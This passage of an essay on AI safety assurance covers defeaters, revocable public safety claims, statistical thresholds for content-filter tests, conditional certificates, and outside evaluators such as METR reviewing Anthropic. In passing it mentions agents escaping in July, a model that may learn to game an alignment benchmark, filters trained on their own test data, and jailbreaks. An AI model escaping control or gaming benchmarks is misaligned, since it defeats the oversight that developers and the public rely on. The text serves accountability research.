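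The lost support then passes upward, because a claim counts as true only if everything it directly depends on is true. In logical form, the rule for an ordinary step with a defeater is:

$$\text{side claim} \land \text{lower claims} \land \neg\,\text{defeater} \Rightarrow \text{claim above}$$

A single open doubt near the bottom can therefore leave the top claim unsupported without making it false. Even if the 5,000 requests were not a fair sample, the filter might still block 99 in 100 of the requests people really send.

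Engineers confirm a defeater when they find sound support for it, and they must then change the argument and perhaps the system. They refute a defeater when they show that it is false, which restores the claim. They can keep a refuted defeater in the case as commentary, so a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer.

One way to refute a defeater is with another defeater, which engineers call a second-level defeater. An ordinary second-level defeater is not enough under the status rules, because it only leaves its target unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still counts against the claim. An exact defeater is enough because it is the precise negation of its target, so if the exact defeater is true, the target is false.

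Engineers can also accept a defeater they can't refute as a residual risk. They must explain why the risk is tolerable, given how likely it is and how much damage it could do. The rules then treat the defeater as false, even though nobody has shown that it is, so it stops counting against the claim.

These rules resemble Pollock's. In his theory, a conclusion stands only if everything it immediately depends on stands and every defeater aimed at it is itself defeated (Koons 2025, *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*). But Pollock's defeaters are reasons, whereas Assurance 2.0 allows an unexplained worry to suspend a claim. That is sensible among colleagues who want to find mistakes, but if the public could do the same, a competitor could suspend a company's claim without giving a reason.

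### The filter case, worked through

Suppose that after the company publishes its claim, an engineer notices that 500 of the 5,000 test requests were in the filter's training data. The engineer adds a defeater to the case: "The test result is unreliable because overlap with the training data inflated it."

| Part of the case | Before the doubt | Doubt open | Doubt refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim: at most 1 in 100 prohibited requests gets past | True | Unsupported | True |
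| In the test, 31 of 5,000 got past | True | True | True |
| The test requests were a fair sample | True | Unsupported | True |
| The public product uses the tested version | True | True | True |
| Defeater: the overlap made the result too good to rely on | Absent | Unsupported | False |
| Second-level defeater: the overlap did not make the result too good to rely on | Absent | Absent | True |

The second-level defeater is exact, and its evidence is a recount that excludes the 500 requests. In that recount, 30 of the remaining 4,500 requests (0.67%) got past. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a count that low would occur about 1% of the time.

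The recount could have confirmed the defeater. If the training data had contained 4,000 of the requests, and 25 of the 1,000 new ones had got past the filter, the miss rate on new requests would have been 2.5%. The company would then have had to improve the filter or make a weaker claim.

Developers can't honestly refute some doubts. For example, after the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6, a developer in a similar position would struggle to refute "a skilled attacker can get past the filter at will". It could accept this as a residual risk, and the top claim would still count as true. Customers would see the claim marked "in force" but wouldn't see the risk.

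Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. They add that regulators, users and developers all need a say in how much risk to tolerate. With the filter, the company would be accepting a risk that falls mostly on other people. At a minimum, it should publish the accepted risks next to the claim, or narrow the claim to plainly exclude skilled attackers.

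### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers prefer to start from the claim that a system is unsafe. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed supporting a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted the idea to safety as eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate it with a newly installed electric light. The engineer assumes the light is faulty, then rules out a bad bulb, a bad switch and bad wiring.

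The engineer would suppose that more than 1 in 100 requests get past the filter, despite the February result. The test requests might have been too easy, the graders might have overlooked misses, or the public product might use a different version of it. If the engineer can rule out every such explanation, the original claim stands.

The argument in an eliminative case consists of defeaters, which in a conventional case are comments on the argument. Engineers therefore cannot leave them out of the finished eliminative case. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, explains that confidence grows as engineers deal with each doubt, and that the remaining doubts stay in the case as residual risks. An eliminative case is therefore a good place to look for revocation conditions.

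In the light example, a list of present faults would miss future ones. The bulb, switch and wiring may all work today, but the bulb could burn out next week. For a claim that stays on a web page for months, such later failures matter most.

### From working note to standing condition

In Assurance 2.0, defeaters are "transient". Engineers raise them while developing or reviewing a case, and by the end they should have refuted each one or accepted it as a residual risk. A revocation condition, by contrast, applies once the case is finished. It describes something that has not happened at the time of publication, and somebody must keep checking whether it has happened since.

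A defeater has to be reworded before it can serve as a standing condition. "The test requests overlap with the training data" is a doubt that an engineer can settle once. As a standing condition, it might read, "The claim lapses if more than 5% of the requests in any monthly test have appeared in the filter's training data." This version needs a threshold, a date and a person with access to the training data.

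Relevance is harder to settle in advance. In Assurance 2.0, a person judges whether a defeater affects the claim it points to, and the software works out the consequences on the assumption that this judgment is right. For revocation to be automatic, the company has to make the judgment before the event, without knowing the details. It may sometimes get this wrong and lose a claim that is still true. But if it waits until afterwards, it will be judging whether its own bad news is relevant to the claim.

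A vague doubt is useful in a private review, but it doesn't work as a public condition because nobody can tell when it has come true. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a standard card that records, among other things, what triggers a defeater, how often it occurs, who found it, how to monitor it and what risk remains.

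One example card concerns a drone that must detect nearby aircraft. Glare or cloud can make its sensors disagree, so that it switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card marks this defeater as open and reports that it appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. In two of eight flights, evasive maneuvers came more than 1.5 seconds late. This comes close to a usable revocation condition, but the card doesn't specify how many late maneuvers would end the claim that the drone "reliably" detects hazards.

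A company also needs a public status for claims that are "unsupported", such as "under review" with a deadline. This would fit the logic of the method better than treating every claim as either in force or revoked. Revoking a claim over every open doubt would alarm customers each time an engineer had a worry, while revoking it only for confirmed defeaters would let a company keep the claim in force by investigating slowly.

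Withdrawing a claim also does not undo what people did while it was in force. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write product code. It raises timing problems for a claim about taking the agent down, including that the agent's code is already in shipped products. A customer that relied on a revoked claim may also need to inspect its own products.

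### Waymo and the difference between a defeater and bad news

An embarrassing event does not always damage a safety argument. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. On November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

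The November incidents do not rebut the 82% figure. Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries, and its analysis stopped in June. Even a few injury crashes would not have changed the figure much. An 82% reduction means 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had, so Waymo's crash rate would have to nearly triple to reach half the human rate.

The incidents do not undercut the figure either, because driving into a construction closure does not suggest that Waymo miscounted crashes or chose the wrong human drivers for comparison. Evidence of either mistake would be a defeater, even if the press never reported it.

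The incidents could weaken a different claim much more. "Our cars are safer than human drivers on freeways" is about the present and one type of road. If freeways made up only a small share of the 270 million miles, the incidents would be a reason to doubt that the overall average applies to freeways. The patrol car incident would directly rebut the claim "our cars always stop when police hold back traffic".

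California could therefore have good reason to restrict the cars while Waymo's published statistic remains true. A company could abuse this distinction by dismissing every failure as irrelevant to what it literally claimed. Conditions written in advance would make that harder. For example, Waymo could announce that its claim lapses if the reduction falls below 70% over any 50 million miles, or if an outside audit finds a serious error in the comparison with human drivers.

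### Using language models to find defeaters

Engineers tend to overlook flaws in their own arguments, so researchers have built tools such as *CoDefeater* (2024) that use language models to look for defeaters. Viger reported on 171 defeaters that a model generated for two industrial cases, one about a car's adaptive cruise control and one about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. About 52% gave concrete information on what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% could not be repaired. Eight practitioners who tried the method added about 32% of the model's suggestions to their own cases. The people and the model each found some defeaters that the other missed.

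Viger argues that a model's mistakes in suggesting defeaters are fairly harmless, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is reasonable when an engineer reads each suggestion and can discard it. If a company published the suggestions as revocation conditions without checking them, false doubts could lead it to withdraw true claims, and customers would learn to ignore the revocation notices.

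Human checking is less reliable than one might hope. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compares two experts' ratings of these defeaters using Cohen's kappa, a score on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest score was 0.442, for how well the cruise control defeaters identified the part of the case they challenged. The experts agreed on whether the defeater gave a good reason for its challenge for 42 of those 75 defeaters, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

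Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to rate defeaters, with an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.84 out of 1. They trained it on defeaters that both experts had rated the same way, so it can apply the experts' shared standards more consistently than they did, but it can't be used to decide which expert was right when they disagreed. If two neutral experts disagree this often about whether a doubt is well founded, a company and its critics will surely disagree too after an accident. That is a strong reason to settle a condition's relevance before publishing it.

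In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman were more skeptical of the approach. They reviewed 14 works and concluded that none had shown it to be effective. Six tested whether models could reproduce parts of arguments or defeaters that people had already written, which the models might have seen in training. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly found that such tools had limited coverage and relied on human judgment.

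Models have improved much since these studies, so the results probably understate what current models can find. Graydon and Lehman's other question applies however good the models are. They noticed that many published defeaters are ordinary hazards, such as a power failure, which a standard safety analysis should find anyway. If so, searching for defeaters adds most when it looks for flaws in the argument itself, such as test requests that were too easy.

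### Which doubts matter most

A long list of defeaters is hard to monitor, so a developer has to choose which ones to track. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest ranking defeaters by four factors: how much a defeater could reduce confidence in the top claim, how badly it could damage the logic of the argument, how likely engineers are to confirm it, and how much work it would take to resolve.

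This ranking is meant to help engineers decide what to investigate, but it also helps in choosing revocation conditions. A company should resolve a serious doubt before publication if that takes only a few days. The best candidates for standing conditions are serious doubts that no work before publication can settle, such as whether attackers will invent a new method.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also calculated how quickly small doubts add up. They studied a fragment of an "inability" argument, which supports a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, much like OpenAI's claim about Sol and Terra. The fragment had seven parts, and all of them had to hold. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part:

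$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

If an argument has seven parts and developers have 95% confidence in each, their confidence in the conclusion drops to about 70%. To have 95% confidence in the conclusion, they would need about 99.3% in each part. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and several different arguments for the same claim could improve the result. Even so, they doubt that developers can reach 99.3% on judgments about uncertain future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

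This favors narrow public claims. The filter claim depends on three lower claims, so 95% confidence overall requires about 98.3% in each, which is demanding but easier to imagine. A claim such as "this model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack" depends on many more lower claims. Adding a revocation condition doesn't make that claim better supported on the day it is published.

### Criticism of frontier safety cases

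Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues argue that work on safety cases for frontier AI uses the name from older industries but leaves out much of the practice. Engineers in those industries start the case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Most proposals for frontier AI describe an argument that the developer assembles after training to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test planes did not crash.

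They warn that the result could be "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made. A list of revocation conditions written at the last minute would have the same weakness. A developer that lists its defeaters early can redesign the filter or its tests in response, but one that waits until release can only disclose or withhold them.

They criticize one template for supporting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. This omission matters especially for undercutting defeaters, which target that argument. A reviewer can't easily challenge a company's reason for trusting a test if the company never states it.

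Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a company can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody there fully understands. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but time pressure and AI-generated documents weaken that inference. The researchers propose that whoever approves a release should show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and should record what they do not understand. They devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

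For a bound claim, a useful check would be to ask that person why each revocation condition is there. Someone who can't explain why 20 misses should end the filter claim probably can't judge whether a surprise in April should end it too.

### No list is complete

The main objection to revocation conditions is that nobody can list everything that might undo a safety argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about laws of nature that have exceptions. We know there are exceptions we have not met and may be unable to imagine. A person who relies on a list anyway assumes a "closed world", in which nothing outside the list will interfere. A reader who sees that none of a claim's published conditions has occurred may make that assumption without noticing.

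Rushby replies that engineers don't have to prove they have found every hazard. They can present evidence of what method they used to search for hazards, how carefully they applied it and how well it has worked in the past. Others can then examine the claim that the search was good enough. This is convincing for a mature technology with a long record of accidents and near misses, but frontier AI developers have no comparable record and keep releasing models with new abilities. Even for conventional systems, Rushby and his Assurance 2.0 coauthors concede that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".

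Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that developers bring in external challengers whose job is to find flaws in the safety case, because a developer has blind spots about its own system. External challengers would also make it harder to game the list of defeaters. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company leaves out serious defeaters or fills the list with trivial ones to make its argument look robust. A company that binds a claim has an obvious opportunity to do this, because it chooses the events that would revoke the claim.

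A developer can also write conditions about results instead of causes. For example, a claim could lapse if a model takes part in breaking into another company's systems. Writing that condition did not require OpenAI to predict how its agents would escape in July. The monthly limit on the filter's misses works the same way.

Conditions about results work well for rebutting defeaters, but they depend on a sound test. If the company trains the filter on the monthly test requests, the filter will miss fewer of them and the claim will stay in force, even though the filter is no better at stopping new requests. The company therefore has to list separately the ways the test could mislead, and omissions from that list are much harder to notice.

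## Conditions that outsiders can check

A revocation condition protects the public only if someone outside the company can tell whether the event has happened. Otherwise the company decides when its own claim ends. A usable condition has four properties: people can observe the event, the question of whether it happened has a yes-or-no answer, someone reports the answer in time, and the company does not have sole control over it. Such a condition is fairly easy to write for a filter's miss rate, but much harder for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

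### The four properties

For the filter, the event is a count of prohibited requests that got past it. Anyone with the requests, an ordinary account and the usage policy could repeat the test. Suppose instead that a developer claims its model "cannot build a working exploit for a fully updated web browser by itself". This claim ends if the model builds one, but an outsider may never see that happen because the public product refuses such requests. An outsider who did see it could not publish the exploit without helping attackers, so a trusted tester would have to confirm it privately. Claims about biological weapons are even harder to check. Nobody should carry the experiment through to the end, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work.

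A count also gives a yes-or-no answer, as long as people agree on what a miss is. The browser claim needs much more drafting, because the company would have to specify which browser and version, how long the model may work, which tools it has, and whether a hint from a person disqualifies the result. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because a condition in OpenAI's framework could be read in two ways.

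The monthly test in the original filter example can catch a failure late. If the testing firm runs the test on the first of the month and posts the result on the tenth, a filter that breaks on June 2 keeps its "in force" label until July 10. More frequent tests would shorten the delay. The browser claim has no natural test schedule, because testers may get better at using the model even if the model stays the same.

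If an outside firm writes the requests, the company has less control over the filter's result, but it could still recognize the firm's account and apply a stricter filter to it. The firm should therefore test through ordinary accounts that the company can't identify. An outsider would still need the developer's permission to test the browser claim, because only the developer can provide a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

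### Better tests of the same model

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why claims about a model's abilities are unstable. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. What it can do also depends on how people prompt it, what further training it gets and what software surrounds it.

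The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model can build the exploit in 1 of every 1,000 independent attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures, and might reasonably report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. If a second tester also makes 5,000 attempts, the claim will probably fail, even though nobody has changed the model.

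The company could limit its claim to what the first tester found: "In 100 attempts of up to eight hours each, the model did not build a working exploit." That sentence will stay true but, like OpenAI's claim about Sol and Terra, it can become a poor guide to what the model can do. It would be better to keep the broader claim and make it depend on current methods. For example, the claim could lapse if an agreed tester gets a working exploit using less than $10,000 of computing, and the company could be required to repeat its tests whenever researchers publish a method that raises scores on similar tasks. The $10,000 limit is somewhat arbitrary, but without a limit the claim would depend on how much testers were willing to spend.

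Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of checking. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on an alignment benchmark may have learned to game it. Cotra would prefer that outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, instead of checking claims in a safety case.

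A claim such as "our models will not escape our control" is hard to bind to a revocation condition. No test result would clearly refute it, so any condition would be a guess about which tests matter. Narrower claims are easier to bind. For example, "our cyber evaluations run without internet access" concerns the same risk, and a network log can show that it is false.

### Certificates that fall to a weaker guarantee

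Engineers have already built safety claims whose status changes with conditions in the field. In farming, for example, a technology called Tractor Implement Management lets a towed machine, such as a baler, control the tractor's speed and steering. The tractor and baler may come from different manufacturers, and there are too many combinations to test in advance. Manufacturers originally offered such automation only for specific pairs they had analyzed together.

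*WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) describes an alternative, the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert. Each certificate contains several guarantees, which are safety properties that hold under certain conditions. Some conditions are demands, which are safety properties that another machine must guarantee. The others are runtime evidence, which can be any yes-or-no check made while the machine is in use.

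The baler's manufacturer starts by listing hazards. The tractor stops so that the baler can eject a finished bale, and if the tractor then started moving by itself, it could kill someone nearby. An agricultural safety standard sets levels for how dependable the protection against such a hazard must be. The tractor needs level d near housing, where bystanders are common, but only the less demanding level c in remote fields.

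The manufacturer then defines guarantees from best to worst and works out what each one requires. Here is a simplified version for the hazard of the tractor starting by itself.

| Guarantee | Conditions | What the baler may do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The tractor guarantees level d | Control the tractor anywhere |
| Medium | The tractor guarantees level c, and GPS and map data place it away from housing | Control the tractor in that area |
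| Default | None | Work without steering the tractor or starting it from standstill |

Each row is a logical formula. For the medium guarantee it is:

$$G_{\text{medium}} = D_{\text{level c}} \land R_{\text{remote}}$$

Here D is the demand on the tractor and R is the runtime evidence about location. Both must be true for the guarantee G to hold. Before anyone uses the certificate, safety experts or an authorized body check by hand that the guarantees follow from their conditions.

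When a farmer connects the machines in the field, the devices that don't depend on any others check their own conditions first and pass the results to the devices that depend on them. The baling software then selects the best guarantee whose conditions are all true. With a level c tractor in a remote field, that is the medium guarantee. If the tractor loses its GPS signal, condition R is no longer true and the baler falls back to the default guarantee, so the farmer has to steer but can keep working.

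The status can change during use only if the machines keep checking. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, describe a design in which software periodically evaluates the safety argument and recertifies the system if sensor data change the evidence. They consider it unrealistic to automate the search for new hazards, because it takes human effort and judgment. Such a certificate can therefore respond only to failures that engineers anticipated.

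An AI company could add weaker fallback versions of its filter claim in the same way. The first claim might be "at most 1 in 100 prohibited requests gets past" and the second "at most 5 in 100". If both failed, the company would make no claim about the rate. If a test of 1,000 prohibited requests found 30 misses, the first claim would lapse and the second would replace it. The test would support the second claim well, because a filter that let through 5 in 100 would produce 30 or fewer misses less than 1% of the time. Customers would still have a figure they could use after the first claim failed.

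The comparison is limited because a baler that loses its guarantee stops steering, whereas a school that relies on a filter may not notice that the claim has changed. ConSerts also depend on their sensors. Schneider and colleagues assume in their example that the GPS check is safe. They leave to later work the problem of uncertain or incomplete observations, which is most of the difficulty for AI safety claims.

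### Measurements tied to a claim

Safety performance indicators are a simpler version of the idea. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, helped establish them through UL 4600, a safety standard first published in 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. Each indicator links a claim in the safety case to a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least no longer supported, and engineers have to find out why.

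Companies measure many things that are not safety performance indicators in this sense. A robotaxi operator might track how many rides it gives per day, or how often passengers complain about hard braking. A bad month on either measure would not contradict anything in the operator's safety case.

An indicator can also give a warning before anyone gets hurt. Suppose an operator's safety case depends on the claim that its cars lose track of a pedestrian for more than half a second in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. If the cars' logs show 3 in 10,000, that claim has failed, even if every car braked in time. A change in the rate of injury crashes might take months to show because such crashes are so rare.

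The filter's miss rate could be an indicator for the company's top claim. A second indicator could measure how much the test requests overlap with the filter's training data, with the 5% limit as its threshold. This would cover the lower claim that the requests are new to the filter. If the overlap reached 8%, the top claim would become unsupported under the rules for defeaters, even if the miss rate looked excellent.

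UL 4600 is for the people who build and assess a product, and the indicators don't have to be public. A company that published them would also have to explain which public claim each one supports, because most customers wouldn't know what "Overlap: 8%" means.

### Machine-readable claims about AI

Two recent proposals would put AI safety claims in a form that software can check. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* defines a record called a Formal Safety Assertion, which holds the property's name, a plain-language description, the measurement used, the value obtained, the evidence and the context in which the claim applies. In Zhao's example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under a standard attack, and the context names the model type, dataset and software version.

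The evidence includes a cryptographic hash of the model, which is a short code calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. This would solve a common problem with a claim's scope, because a company could not quietly update its model and present the old result as applying to the new one. But outsiders would need to know the hash of the model they were using, and a company that provides a model over the internet can report any hash it likes.

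Zhao also gives rules for what happens to a claim when developers combine or change components. For example, a claim that a dataset is free of personal information is either true or false. Once developers train a model on the dataset, Zhao's software replaces that claim with a measured score based on how much the model has memorized. A release policy sets minimum scores, such as 0.95 for resistance to jailbreaks, and the software blocks any release that scores below a minimum.

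Such rules can contain errors that are easy to miss. Zhao suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious estimate for the pair is the lower score, 0.6. But if the two make their mistakes on different inputs, both may be right only 40% of the time, and a system that resolved disagreements badly could score close to 0.4. The software would then automatically calculate a safety claim from the 0.6 estimate and, by applying the policy consistently, approve a system that should have failed.

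Lee and colleagues give outsiders a larger role. Developers would use software to build a safety case and link its claims to live measurements. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use a second tool, a validator, to check that the evidence is authentic and that the safeguards still work. A registry would store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare them over time.

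A registry would suit revocable claims well because it could record when each claim was in force and what ended it. A company could not edit that history the way it can edit its own website. Lee and colleagues also point out that many organizations build products on another company's model, which may change without notice. If a supplier updated its model, a hospital's chatbot could lose the basis for its safety claim, and neither the hospital nor its patients would know unless the supplier's record was linked to the hospital's.

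### How often a true claim would lapse

Automatic checks need a threshold, and chance affects how often results cross it. Suppose the testing firm sends the filter 300 new prohibited requests every week, and the true miss rate is exactly 1%, so the claim is true. The filter will miss 3 requests a week on average, but the number will vary.

If each request has the same small chance of getting past, and the outcome of one doesn't affect another, the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation of the chance of exactly k misses:

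$$P(X = k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}, \qquad \lambda = 300 \times 0.01 = 3$$

To find the chance of 8 or more misses, add up the chances of 0 to 7 and subtract the total from 1. The result is 0.0119, or about 1.2%. A rule that revokes the claim at 8 misses would therefore make a mistake in about 1 week out of 84, which seems acceptable. But the firm runs the test 52 times a year, and the chance of at least one mistake is:

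$$1 - (1 - 0.0119)^{52} \approx 0.46$$

A company with a true claim would have a 46% chance of losing it by accident within a year. If the rule required 10 misses, the weekly chance would fall to about 0.1% and the yearly chance to about 6%.

The higher threshold also makes it harder to catch a bad filter. If the true rate rises to 3%, the firm should expect 9 misses a week. The chance of reaching 8 in any one week is about 68%, and the chance of reaching 10 is about 41%. With the threshold at 10, the bad filter has about a 12% chance of passing four weekly tests in a row.

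A company can avoid much of this trade-off by claiming less than its evidence supports. The 46% applies to a filter exactly at the limit, but in the February test the filter missed only 0.62% of requests. If that is the true rate, a threshold of 8 misses would wrongly revoke the claim in about 3.5% of years.

Weekly tests catch a failing filter much sooner than monthly ones only when it fails badly. The original rule, which revoked the claim at 20 or more misses in a monthly test of 1,000, would catch a filter with a 3% miss rate about 98% of the time. Counting the wait for the next test, this would take a little over two weeks on average, compared with just under two for the weekly rule with a threshold of 10. At a miss rate of 10%, the next test of either kind would almost certainly catch the filter, and the wait would be at most seven days with weekly tests but up to a month with monthly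 ones.

### When the tests are not independent

The calculation assumes the requests are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the firm saves time by inventing 30 tricks and writing 10 versions of each. If the filter either stops all 10 versions of a trick or misses all 10, a single successful trick reaches the higher threshold. With a true miss rate of 1%, the chance of a false alarm in any week would then be about 26% rather than 0.1%. The firm can avoid this by using 300 different tricks, or by counting tricks instead of requests and setting a new threshold.

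The yearly figures also assume that the firm writes new requests every week. If it reused the same 300, an unchanged filter would give nearly the same result each time. Chance would cause fewer false alarms, but the test would provide very little evidence of how the filter handles new requests.

Grading mistakes can matter even more than chance. If the grading program mistakenly records 1 in 200 blocked requests as a miss, the weekly chance of reaching 8 misses rises from 1.2% to about 8.5%. A person should therefore check the recorded misses before the firm publishes its count. This takes little time because there are usually only a few misses to check.

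### Suspending a claim first

A company can combine a sensitive rule with a cautious one. Eight misses could suspend the claim, and the firm could then send 1,000 more requests within a few days. If 20 or more got past, the claim would be revoked. Otherwise it would take effect again.

| Rule | Wrongly revokes a true claim within a year | Catches a 3% miss rate in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke at 8 misses in 300 | 46% | 68% |
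| Revoke at 10 misses in 300 | 6% | 41% |
| Suspend at 8 in 300, then revoke at 20 in a further 1,000 | 0.2% | 66% |

The last rule catches a bad filter almost as often as the first and very rarely revokes a true claim. A true claim that fails the first sample by chance is unlikely to fail a second, larger one. However, a true claim at the limit still has a 46% chance of being suspended at least once during the year, so customers would have to learn that "under review" often ends with no problem found.

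The review still needs a deadline. If the second result doesn't appear within, say, seven days, the suspension should become a revocation. The company should also stop advertising the claim during the review.

Suspension is less useful for the browser claim. If a tester produces a working exploit, the only question is whether the model built it under the stated conditions. A larger sample would show how often the model succeeds, but one confirmed success is enough to refute the claim that the model cannot build one.

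### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Many claims about frontier models depend on information that only the developer has, so someone has to review it on the public's behalf. For example, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it relied partly on internal documents that Anthropic provided, written answers to questions and interviews with staff. In early 2026, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

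An evaluator in this position can find that a claim lacks support without showing that it is false. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section on the risks of automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

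The terms of such reviews matter as much as the evaluator's skill. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers know this only because METR could publish the review. Under the same terms, a company could block a damaging review, and the public might never learn that it existed.

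Anthropic announced a different arrangement on October 15, 2026. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its own risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto what they publish.

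Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

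One of Anthropic's claims shows what this access can add. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

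METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording may have been true, but readers would not have guessed from it how close the number was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

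The same case shows how hard it is to get a yes-or-no answer from an uncertain measurement. METR later made its own estimate of a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

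Suppose that Anthropic had promised to withdraw a claim once this figure reached 2. The claim would stand if the test used the estimate of 1.9, but it would have lapsed if the upper end of the interval had to stay below 2. If the analysis included every developer's models, the figure would seem fairly far from the threshold. A condition based on such an estimate must specify the data, the method and which number triggers withdrawal. The upper end is better for an early warning, which is meant to prompt action before anyone is sure.

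### What the evaluator could publish

The public saw little of the evidence that METR had access to. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. It had the right to redact anything non-public, which is much broader than the narrow categories it announced in October. The assessment began in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

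Cotra argued in September that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view. They can't do that here, so they have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations.

These redactions would matter less for a bound claim, because a revocation condition needs only METR's overall conclusion, and METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic could publish a claim that lapses if METR states that the evidence no longer supports it, and METR could make that statement without revealing anything confidential. At present, METR can publish a finding that contradicts one of Anthropic's claims, but the claim stays up until Anthropic changes it.

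Speed is a bigger problem. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR published its doubts about the August report on November 5. That is quick for research, but far too slow for a condition that someone ought to check every week. An evaluator inside the company would do better to spend its time checking that an automatic monitor works and reading the monitor's results itself.

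METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it received free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data. It still needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access, so a claim that depends on METR should also lapse if METR loses that access, for the same reason that the filter claim lapses if no test result appears.

A single evaluator is also hard to check. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If a second organization could run the same test and get the same answer, the public would not need to trust METR as much. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face.

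### Auditors under the White House Accord

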